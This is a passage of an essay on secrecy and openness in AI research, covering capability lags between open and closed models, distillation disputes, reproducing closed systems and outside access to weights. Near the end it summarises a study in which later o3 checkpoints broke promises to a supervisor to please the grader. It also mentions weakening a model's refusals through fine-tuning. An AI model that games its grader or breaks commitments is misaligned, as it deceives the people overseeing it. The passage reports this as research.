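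Kantrowitz started from the philosopher Karl Popper's view that science advances by trying ideas and eliminating errors, and argued that secrecy hinders both. A person with an unusual idea usually has to win support outside an organisation before its leaders will listen, which secrecy prevents. Kantrowitz also distinguished ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone important, from "cherished" ones, which powerful people want to keep for reasons of prestige, politics or money. In open science, critics can attack a cherished error at meetings and in journals, but in a secret project the argument becomes a political fight that the more powerful side tends to win.

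He expected the damage to be greatest in ambitious projects, because small, well-understood improvements need little new knowledge. He also expected it to grow over time, as people learned to use secrecy to hide failure and advance their careers. But he accepted that secrecy could work well briefly in an emergency. A new organisation might recruit people who still had the habits of open science, and get the military benefit of secrecy before bad habits spread.

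The essay contains few detailed cases, and Kantrowitz admitted that researchers like him were biased towards openness. His best example was cryptography. The US National Security Agency (NSA) objected to public research by a handful of mathematicians because it might show other countries that their codes were weak. Kantrowitz replied that if a few outsiders could find what foreign secret agencies had missed, they could probably find what the NSA had missed too.

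Cryptography also provides a strong counterexample to the idea that long-term secrecy holds research back. In 1994 Don Coppersmith of IBM revealed that the company's researchers had known in 1974 about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method of attacking codes, and that the NSA had known about it too. Academics did not publish it until around 1990. By 1974 the NSA had been secretive for more than twenty years, since its founding, and had still kept up with difficult mathematics.

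AI companies face some of the criticism that Kantrowitz thought secret projects lacked. Customers complain about bad models, competitors release better ones, and large laboratories employ many researchers who can criticise one another. His argument applies more strongly to judgements that outsiders can't easily test, such as whether a safety method works or whether an expensive line of research deserves more money. But openness only gives critics a chance to object, and it did not prevent an avoidable mistake in Marin's 32B run.

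### The Manhattan Project

The wartime programme to build the atomic bomb is the most famous success of secret research. The US Army took charge in 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945. The project was new, urgent and staffed largely by university scientists, so its success fits Kantrowitz's exception for emergencies. It also began with published science. Researchers in Germany discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and physicists in several countries wrote openly about it throughout 1939.

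The project was more open internally than its reputation suggests. Its military head, General Leslie Groves, wanted people to know only what their jobs required, but Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, persuaded him to let the scientists there discuss the whole problem. In 1944 their measurements showed that the planned design for a plutonium bomb would not work. Within weeks Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around a different approach, which Seth Neddermeyer had proposed the year before and many colleagues had doubted. Scientists working in secret had taken up an unusual idea and abandoned an important mistake, both of which Kantrowitz thought secrecy made difficult.

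Stricter secrecy elsewhere in the project caused the kind of error he described. Workers at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, did not know why storing too much uranium together was dangerous. The physicist Emilio Segrè noticed the problem on a visit from Los Alamos, and Richard Feynman later went there to explain the risk. The plant's engineers could then design safer procedures.

Secrecy may also have kept Germany from correcting a mistake. Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard found that very pure graphite could help sustain a nuclear reaction, and they kept the result out of the journals. Walther Bothe had tested less pure graphite in Germany and concluded that graphite would not work, so the German programme relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much this mattered, since Germany also committed far less money and industry to the bomb. But the example shows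 why a government might accept slower research at home if publication would help an enemy more.

Three years is too short to test Kantrowitz's claim that secret organisations decay. The later work on the hydrogen bomb is a better test. Edward Teller had promoted one design since 1942, and it remained the leading option until 1950, when calculations by Stanisław Ulam and others showed that it would probably fail. This looks very much like a cherished error, but insiders corrected it. Ulam and Teller found a better design in 1951, and the United States tested a bomb based on it in 1952, a decade after the secrecy began. Secrecy may have prolonged the mistake, but there was no open project to compare it with.

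Secrecy also failed to keep out the main rival, the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall passed it information from Los Alamos, and its first bomb closely copied an American design. The public received a limited account in the Smyth Report, which came out days after the bombing of Hiroshima. According to the US Energy Department's OSTI, Groves, Oppenheimer and others had personally checked the report for anything that might help somebody build a weapon. But the bombing had already revealed the most valuable fact, that a bomb could be built. The rumour about the Millennium problems had a similar effect on OpenAI in 2026.

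Like the wartime project, today's AI companies are fairly new, recruited heavily from a field that published most of its work, and still read what others publish. Kantrowitz would expect them to do well in secret for a while, but he didn't say how long, so their success so far can't settle whether he was right. They also depend on the computing power needed to train large models, which is harder to copy than an idea and is AI's nearest equivalent to the plants that processed uranium for the bomb. The Soviet Union had received detailed reports from spies since the war, but it still had to find uranium and build such plants, and it tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the American one. The need for uranium and plants probably protected the American lead more than secrecy did.

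## How long closed labs keep their lead

Most estimates put the best closed AI models two to eight months ahead of the best models that anyone can download. This gap, called the capability lag, is the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. The United States had a much longer lead with the atomic bomb, which it built four years before the Soviet Union did.

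### Calculating the lag

The calculation starts with an open-weight model's score on some test. If the developer released the weights on date D, and the first closed model to score at least as high came out on date T, then

lag = D − T.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag with an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on it, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September 2026. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, so the lag was 64 days. On 3 December K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, and the closed score it had matched was 93 days old, which is Raschka's current figure of about three months. Moonshot had unveiled the model on 23 October, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026), and counting to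 that date gives a lag of 52 days.

Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 when its weights came out on 1 December. Claude Fable 5 had reached that level 175 days earlier, so Ergo was almost six months behind.

These figures cover past leads. The best closed model on 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, and nobody can calculate the length of its lead until an open-weight model matches that score.

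Estimates of one model's lag can differ widely depending on what is measured. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, 71 days behind the closed models of the time, counting from when a closed model had reached the same score. The research firm SemiAnalysis instead measured how long GPT-3.5 Turbo stayed ahead of open models on a set of four benchmarks. It found that they caught up only with that same Llama release, almost 17 months after OpenAI launched GPT-3.5 Turbo. The two estimates also used different tests.

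### Why the estimates differ

The best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI compared the models on a general index that combines many benchmarks. It measured each day's lag from the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. In October 2025, it had estimated a lag of three months.

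The four-month estimate depends heavily on what counts as a match, and it is generous to open models. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as matching a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. When it required the open model's score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. The average gap in scores was eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

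The measured lag also depends on the choice of index. Raschka calculates a lag of 130 days for DeepSeek's R1, released on 20 January 2025, counting from the release of OpenAI's o1-preview. On Epoch AI's index, R1 scored 139.9, above o1-preview (136.0) but below the full o1 (142.8), which OpenAI opened to developers on 17 December 2024. By Raschka's rule, the full o1 would then be the first closed model to match R1, making the lag 34 days. Differences of a few points are within the index's margin of error, so neither figure is clearly wrong.

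Developers also choose which results to publish. DeepSeek's own figures for its V4 Pro model, released in April 2026, put it level with closed models that were about two months old. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put it about eight months behind. CAISI's method comes from the design of school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

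p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI then rescales the abilities so that each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. A gap of 460 points multiplies the odds by 3^2.3, or about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

The two models' scores on public tests were much closer than that. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, V4 Pro scored 90%, GPT-5.5 scored 96% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44%, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. CAISI's estimate is more convincing than DeepSeek's because CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results and reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond score to rule out a faulty set-up. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private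 tests, probably because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones.

Some estimates of the lag cover cybersecurity specifically. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the earlier GLM-5.2. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 matched four-month-old closed models on 70 short tasks. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, it did about as well as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months during most of 2025. Lyptus Research estimated a lag of 5.7 months, according to The Decoder.

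A lag of a few months can leave a wide gap in ability. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, against 76.2% for leading American models. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *On Kimi K3* that the model was at least four months behind overall and probably six, because it did better on benchmarks than in practice.

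*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 lagged by 3.4 months on a general index. The table collects estimates for four models.

| Open-weight model | Shorter estimate | Longer estimate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 34 days, using Epoch AI's scores | 130 days (Raschka) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 months, from DeepSeek's own figures | 8 months (CAISI) |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months (yaroslavvb) | Up to 7 months, cybersecurity only (AISI) |
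| Kimi K3 | 95 days (Raschka) | Probably 6 months (thezvi) |

Someone who wants to run a model on their own computer faces a longer lag. Mozilla's September 2026 survey of open models estimated a general lag of 4.4 months, but Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* notes that this estimate compares models running on large hosted systems. The best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top of the index Mozilla used, and the best that fits on a single chip was 23 points below.

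Mozilla also estimated that the length of tasks that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months. That is a reason to be cautious about extending these trends, since copying can help a follower catch up but not, by itself, take the lead.

### Models that nobody outside has seen

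Each calculation starts on the day a closed model becomes available, but the developer has usually had it for some time. Open-weight developers also have their models before releasing them, so the true lead is

true lead = measured lag + closed developer's delay − open developer's delay.

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, 117 days later. If an open-weight model had matched it on 1 June 2025, the lag would have been 46 days measured from the release, but 163 days from when OpenAI first showed its results. The comparison is approximate because the version OpenAI released differed somewhat from the one it announced.

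Epoch AI notes that leading companies may hold back their most capable models for safety or business reasons, which would make its estimate of the lag too short. Outsiders cannot measure the lead that comes from unreleased models. A company can use an unreleased model in its own research and start on the next one before competitors have seen the first.

### What the lag says about open development

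The lag mostly measures differences in release policy, because companies develop most open-weight models in private. If Anthropic had published the weights of Claude Fable 5.2 at launch, the measured lag would have fallen to zero without any lab changing how it develops models. According to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla counted 16 notable open releases, and none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

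Fully open models are the closest test of openness, and their lag is longer. Olmo 2 32B, the first fully open model to outperform GPT-3.5 Turbo, came out in March 2025, two years after GPT-3.5 Turbo. The Allen Institute said Olmo 2 also beat GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024. GPT-4o mini scores slightly below the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo on Epoch AI's index, so if Olmo 2 was about as good as GPT-4o mini, it was roughly 11 months behind. This estimate is rough because it combines two sets of tests.

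Fully open projects also have much smaller budgets, so it would be fairer to compare models trained with similar amounts of computing. Marin's own tests of its 32B model allow a rough comparison of this kind. The training compute for Marin is estimated at six operations per weight per token, and the figures for the other models are Epoch AI's estimates.

| Model | Where the work happened | Training operations | Average on Marin's 19 tests |
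|---|---|---|---|
| Marin 32B | In public | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 65.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | In private | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 65.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B (Alibaba) | In private | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 68.1 |

Marin's model matched Google's Gemma with about half as much computing. It came out later, so its team could use newer research, and the team chose the tests. Google had also trained Gemma to handle images. Still, nothing in the comparison suggests that working in public made Marin's model worse for the amount of computing it used. Epoch AI's speculative estimate is that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, 54 times as many as Marin 32B and 26 times as many as Marin's 535B model.

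Differences in funding also create gaps between companies that all work in private. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Zhipu's revenue that year was $105 million, according to CAISI. Most of the leading companies' computing goes to experiments, so a larger budget pays for more attempts at finding a good training recipe as well as a larger final training run.

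The available figures can't show how much of a company's lead comes from its researchers and how much from their chips, because money buys both. Epoch AI found that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. But better-paid researchers may produce more partly because they have access to more chips.

If computing were all that mattered, the lag would probably be much longer. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI used about 18 times as much computing for GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as for GPT-4 in March 2023. At that rate of growth, a company with a tenth of the computing would be about 19 months behind. This calculation is crude, since OpenAI later trained the much better GPT-5 with less computing than GPT-4.5. But Chinese companies trail by far less than 19 months, so they must also have found ways to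 use their computing more efficiently, either through their own ideas or by learning from the leaders.

### How knowledge leaves a closed lab

Laboratories that are behind learn most easily from published research, but a closed laboratory in the lead can also read DeepSeek's papers and use its methods. Epoch AI doubts that copying published ideas can make up for a tenfold difference in computing power, partly because both sides can copy them.

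People carry knowledge when they change jobs. California courts will not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so a researcher can leave one San Francisco laboratory and soon start work at another. The researcher is not allowed to take files, but can remember which experiments failed. Epoch AI mentions people leaving OpenAI for the smaller French company Mistral, and others leaving universities for companies with far more chips.

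Competitors can also discover the same thing independently. Knowing that something is possible can be enough to prompt them to look for it, as the rumour about Navier–Stokes prompted OpenAI. Outsiders therefore find it hard to tell whether a similar model came from a leak, a published clue or separate work.

Theft is the most direct way for a competitor to catch up. Stolen weights would give it the finished model, though not the knowledge to build a better one. In January 2024 Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked a version of one of Mistral's models. Methods and hardware designs can leak too. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems.

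Even a lab with perfect information about the leader's methods would need time to use it. Epoch AI gives the example of a new three-month training run, during which the leader keeps improving. It also found that MiniMax and Zhipu use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs. They could skip more of those experiments if copying were easy.

### Distillation and the accusations against Chinese labs

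Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A company can send a strong model thousands of problems, collect the answers and train its own model to produce similar ones. Researchers sometimes use the word only for a method in which the smaller model learns the probabilities that the larger one assigns to each possible token. Customers of a closed model usually get only its text, so most current disputes concern training on that text.

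DeepSeek distilled R1 by training smaller Qwen models on its answers. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition, and 71.5% on GPQA Diamond. A distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% and 62.1%, while one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9% and 33.8%. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the computing needed for broad ability several-fold, which would help a poorer company but probably not close a tenfold gap in computing.

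In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in violation of its terms and its ban on access from China. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, account details and information from industry partners. The three companies did not immediately respond to journalists. Outsiders have not been able to check Anthropic's evidence about who was behind the accounts.

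Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have obtained 100 billion tokens through its alleged campaign, or about 7,700 per exchange. At the same average, Moonshot would have received 26 billion tokens and DeepSeek just over one billion. Epoch AI says about four billion tokens are enough to distil R1. MiniMax and Moonshot could therefore have gained a lot in post-training, but DeepSeek's total looks too small to explain much of its progress, unless it chose its questions very well or used other accounts.

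DeepSeek had faced a similar accusation in January 2025, when OpenAI said it had evidence that the company had distilled its models. When *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on R1 that September, DeepSeek said it had not trained R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that its base model had learned from web pages, which may have contained text generated by other companies' models. A model trained on the web can therefore pick up phrases from OpenAI's models even if its developer didn't intend to copy them.

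Mowshowitz thinks distillation from Claude clearly contributed to Kimi K3 but was "nothing close to the whole story", because K3 was also much larger than its predecessors. Distillation is usually not enough to make a model good at long reasoning, which takes reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. A competitor has to build the software and tasks for that training. Closed companies can make distillation harder by restricting access to their best models or hiding the reasoning behind an answer. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests they may also pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users, which an open-weight developer without a popular service would not have.

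### Rebuilding GPT-3, o1 and AlphaFold

Past attempts show that reproducing a closed system takes more than knowing how it works. OpenAI published a detailed paper on GPT-3 in May 2020 but kept the weights. Meta announced OPT-175B, an open model of similar size, 23 months later, in May 2022, though it gave researchers the full weights only on request. BLOOM, which anyone could download, followed in July. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's 2022 study for the think tank Rethink Priorities, concluded that the cost of computing had slowed the spread of models like GPT-3 the most, followed by a shortage of engineering skill. Well-funded companies such as South Korea's Naver had trained private models of that size within about a year of the GPT-3 paper.

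OpenAI disclosed much less about o1. In September 2024 it said that reinforcement learning had taught the model to reason at length, and showed that the results improved with more training and more time to think. It didn't publish the training method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons. DeepSeek released R1's weights 130 days after o1-preview, with a paper on its method, which rewarded correct answers to problems that a computer could check. On the same day, Moonshot announced a reasoning model trained in a similar way. This suggests that several teams could find the approach once they knew it was possible, though it doesn't rule out that they used OpenAI's outputs.

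Reproducing o1 also took less computation than training the original. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and its speculative estimate for o1 is ten times as many. DeepSeek already had a suitable base model, so it could add the new training without starting from scratch.

Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published the method behind AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* in May 2024 but withheld the code. The system predicts the structures of proteins and the molecules that bind to them. In place of the code, the companies provided a step-by-step outline of the program and a website with a daily limit on predictions. More than 1,000 people signed a letter of protest, because scientists could not properly test the system or build on it without the code. DeepMind released the code that November and offered the weights to academics for non-commercial use.

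By then other groups had rebuilt much of AlphaFold 3. The American company Chai Discovery released a comparable model, Chai-1, in September. In November a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1 with its weights and training code, free for commercial use. It came close to AlphaFold 3's accuracy about six months after the *Nature* paper. Most of the training data was already public, in a database of protein structures that scientists had been filling for decades, and training took far less computing than training a large language model does. According to Epoch AI, an academic team had come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 in seven months with much less information about the method.

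| Closed system | What outsiders knew | Time to a comparable open model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Most of the method | 23 months |
| AlphaFold 2 | Results and an outline | About 7 months |
| AlphaFold 3 | A detailed method, without code | About 6 months |
| o1-preview | Results and a general description | About 4 months |

Of the four cases, GPT-3 had one of the fullest descriptions but took the longest to reproduce. In 2020 few groups had enough chips or experience to train a model that large, and many did not yet think it was worth the money. By 2024 far more companies could reproduce a model from much less information. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a company can't rely on secrecy for a long lead once competitors have the necessary equipment and know what to look for.

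### How much the leading labs still publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scores companies out of 100 for what they disclose about how they build their main models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The companies disclosed least about training data, computing and the effects of their models after release. The researchers had changed some questions and added companies, so the fall does not entirely reflect greater secrecy.

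DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta all scored below the average despite releasing weights. The European Open Source AI Index similarly finds that Meta discloses very little about Llama besides its weights, and rates the Olmo models as far more open.

The transparency index measures what companies say about their products and doesn't count the research papers they hold back. The best evidence on withheld papers comes from staff. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, from interviews with current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish and had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. The company said it still published hundreds of papers a year. The embargo is about as long as the lag between open-weight and closed models, so by the time a paper appears, the best open-weight models may have caught up with the closed models available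 when its embargo began.

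## What outsiders can learn from published weights

Outsiders can study a model even when its developer publishes nothing about how it was made. Some studies require only the model's replies. Others require the weights, so that researchers can examine or change the model's internal activity, and some require the training data as well.

### What researchers do with open models

Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, studied what researchers use weights for. Their study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, began with eight families of open-weight models, including GPT-2, Llama 3 and Mistral. For each family, they took up to 100 of the most-cited papers that named it in the title or abstract. From 557 papers, they kept 258 in which researchers used a model in a way that required the weights. Sixteen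 were duplicates, so the sample contains 242 different papers.

For comparison, they reviewed 195 papers that named GPT-4 or Claude 3. Researchers had used the models in 129 of them, always by prompting. A separate search for researchers who had fine-tuned a closed model through its developer's service added eight papers, for a total of 137.

| Use of an open model | Share of the 258 papers | Possible with a closed model? |
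|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67% | To a limited extent |
| Examining its internal workings | 27% | To a limited extent |
| Compressing it | 27% | No |
| Other modifications | 16% | No |
| Continuing its pretraining | 8% | No |
| Combining it with other models | 8% | No |
| Testing computer hardware | 1% | No |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many papers used a model in several ways. Some of this work spread widely. In 2022, university researchers modified GPT-2 so that its attention ran faster and used less memory, and at least seven other papers in the sample used their method.

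Users can do some fine-tuning on closed models, but the company sets the limits. In June 2025 OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted up to 512 megabytes of data, half its earlier limit, and offered only a few settings. Such limited access was enough for one group to weaken GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with a handful of examples, but users could not see what had changed inside the model.

The study is good evidence of the ways people use weights, but not of how common each use is. Miller and colleagues left out papers that only prompted an open model, so the percentages describe research already known to need weights. A sample of published papers also can't show which projects researchers would have abandoned without open models, or how companies use those models privately. Universities contributed to 87% of the papers, but they also publish more than other organisations. None of the eight model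 families came with its pretraining data, so the study can't measure what access to data would add.

### Which conclusions a closed model can support

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) starts from the conclusion a researcher wants to draw and identifies three problems with closed models.

Versioning is a problem because a company can change or withdraw the model it offers under a given name. Between March and June 2023, for example, the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at recognising prime numbers changed by up to 60%.

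A chat product may add hidden instructions, filters or a web search to its language model, so an outsider can't tell whether the model or one of these additions produced a result.

The information restriction problem is that users usually see only a model's text, but many tests need the probabilities behind it. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a camper who forgot her pillow and filled an old sweater with something instead. A model that understands the situation should give "leaves" a higher probability than "water", but neither may be its first choice, in which case its reply won't show which one it rated higher. Asking the model which word makes more sense tests a different skill.

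Despite these problems, a closed model can still provide evidence that AI is capable of something. If it writes a correct proof of a theorem, then an AI system can prove that theorem, even if outsiders can't see how it did so. But the same result can't support a claim about how the model works, such as that it relied on a particular pattern of internal activity. To support that claim, a researcher has to observe the activity and preferably change it.

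Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to use an open-weight model whenever they can. They make an exception for studies of how AI products affect people, since the products that hundreds of millions of people use are mostly closed.

Outsiders can have several levels of access to a model, ranging from a chat window to a full set of records. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) describe black-box, grey-box and white-box access in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers the records of how a company made and tested a model.

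| Level | What the researcher gets | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Replies to prompts, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Testing behaviour and finding existence proofs |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as word probabilities | Measuring confidence and comparing replies the model did not give |
| White-box | All internal activity, and the ability to fine-tune | Changing the activity to test a cause |
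| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, logs and internal documents | Tracing a behaviour to its training |

Anyone who downloads a model's weights has permanent white-box access to it. A company can offer the same access through its own computers, but it can later withdraw that access.

### Changing a model's internal activity

In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues tested whether a Qwen model with 32 billion weights and 64 layers could detect that someone had tampered with its internal activity.

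They first recorded the model's activity on prompts about a concept, such as cats, and on neutral prompts. The main difference between the two gave them a list of numbers, v, that represents the concept. While the model processed the opening exchange of a conversation, they added this list to the activity h in layers 21 to 42:

h ← h + 20v.

They then stopped adding it and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. They had fixed the words of the opening exchange in advance, so the model could not guess the answer from something odd it had said. It could rely only on the stored results of its earlier processing.

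With no further help, the probability of a "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might detect an injection, the probability rose to 39.9% after an injection and 0.8% without one. Adding random noise of the same size had almost no effect. Injections also shifted the answers to some unrelated trick questions by up to 26 percentage points, so part of the effect may come from general confusion. But the model could often pick the injected concept from a list of nine, which confusion alone would not explain.

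The weights also let Pearson-Vogel and colleagues convert each layer's activity into word probabilities. Around layer 60 the probability of "yes" approached 100%, and the last few layers then reduced it. Someone who saw only the replies could have concluded that the model had noticed nothing.

This experiment requires the weights and a powerful chip, but no training data. Researchers without the hardware can use the National Deep Inference Fabric, an American service that gives them free access to the internal activity of popular open models. A closed company could provide a similar service without releasing its weights, but Michaelov and colleagues knew of none that did.

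### Tracing a behaviour to its training data

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) found that Olmo 2, an earlier Allen Institute model, refused harmful requests but sometimes complied if the user added a harmless instruction such as a word limit. This fault appeared after the stage of post-training that uses pairs of better and worse answers. Xiao and Aranguri wanted to know which of the 378,341 pairs had caused it.

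They took the checkpoint saved just before that stage and recorded its average internal activity as it processed harmful replies and refusals to the same prompts. The difference between the two is a list of numbers, b, that represents the fault. For each training pair they subtracted the activity for the worse answer from the activity for the better one, which gave a list d. They then scored each pair by how closely the two lists pointed in the same direction:

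score = (b · d) / (‖b‖ ‖d‖).

A score near 1 means training on the pair should push the model towards the fault. Many of the top-scoring pairs had been mislabelled, with a harmful answer marked as better than a refusal.

A high score is only a correlation, so Xiao and Aranguri changed the data and repeated the training.

| Change to the training data | Harmful replies to the test prompts |
|---|---|
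| None | 7.6% |
| Remove 30,000 random pairs | 6.7% |
| Remove the 30,000 top-scoring pairs | 2.9% |
| Swap the better and worse answers in those pairs | 1.7% |

The comparison with random pairs makes this strong evidence that the top-scoring data caused much of the fault. But when Xiao and Aranguri removed only 3,000 pairs, they got a better result by asking another AI model to rate how toxic the answers were than by using the scoring method. They tested only one fault in one family of models.

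Someone with only the final weights could have found the fault, but could not have traced it to the mislabelled pairs or tested that explanation. Doing so required the data, the earlier checkpoint, the training code and enough computing power to retrain the model. Xiao and Aranguri wrote that Olmo was the only recent, competitive model family with published data, checkpoints and code, though Marin and Instella-MoE now publish similar records. James Landay of Stanford HAI adds that outsiders can't use finished weights to test new architectures at the scale where new behaviour appears.

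### Repeating an experiment years later

Suppose a doctor wants to repeat a 2024 experiment in which a language model diagnosed patients from their notes. She needs the same notes, prompts, settings, code and version of the model. If the original researchers used an open-weight model, she can download the same file, but if they used a closed one, she depends on the company still offering that version.

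A model available only through a company's servers often won't stay available long enough for others to repeat a study that used it. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, searched the abstracts of biomedical papers and found 8,931 uses of the 50 most popular models. In 42% of cases, the company had retired the model before the paper came out or planned to do so within two years. Of the 172 papers that used Claude Sonnet 3.5, 57 appeared after Anthropic had withdrawn it. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) describes an experiment on eight hosted models, four of which became unavailable a month after the measurements.

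In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat published work and found that losing the model is only one obstacle. They started with 85 papers on software engineering, of which 69 used OpenAI's models. Only 18 of those seemed to come with complete materials, and only five could be run. None of the five gave fully the same results, and two gave partly the same ones. Withdrawn models caused problems for five of the 18 papers, and missing files for six. Fifty of the original 85 papers had no usable code or data, which open weights would not have fixed.

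One of the five papers reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9% of a set of Python programs correctly into other languages. Angermeir and colleagues got between 46% and 55%. The original paper didn't specify which version of GPT-4 it used, so nobody can tell whether the drop came from a different model or something else.

OpenAI offers dated versions of its models and says it doesn't change them. This helps researchers repeat an experiment while the version is available, though outsiders can't check that it stays the same. Even with open weights, results can differ slightly between chips and software. A website can also delete the weights, so Wolfrath and colleagues recommend archiving them alongside the paper.

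### What closed labs can see, and whom they let in

A closed lab has its own weights, training data and checkpoints, so its staff can do all of this work on stronger models than outsiders can download. A lab sometimes invites outsiders to take part.

For *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, worked with OpenAI on checkpoints from a version of o3 trained without safety measures. The researchers wanted to know whether training had taught the model to please the grader, the program that scores its work, instead of doing what its developers wanted.

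Researchers trained two copies of a checkpoint on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other copy's said the reverse. The researchers then gave each copy a task it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when told the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when told the grader rewards honesty |
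|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78, so the later checkpoint depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. Outsiders could not have learned this from o3's replies or even from its final weights, because the evidence comes from comparing checkpoints. They can't repeat the experiment on o3 without OpenAI's permission, but Højmark and colleagues used the same method on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, where anyone can check the results.

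Some companies also give outsiders access to models they have not released. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning, along with private information about how the companies used and monitored AI. Anthropic also shared unpublished material for METR's review of Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automated research (METR, 2026).

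According to Charnock and colleagues, outside testers often have only black-box access and a few days to work, and two groups had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Companies have reasons to limit access, since a tester can use word probabilities to work out parts of a model's design, and one who works for several companies may carry knowledge between them. Charnock and colleagues think companies could manage these risks with confidentiality agreements and systems that let testers run approved operations without copying the weights. When access is voluntary, though, the company still chooses who tests its models.

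### Do results on open models carry over?

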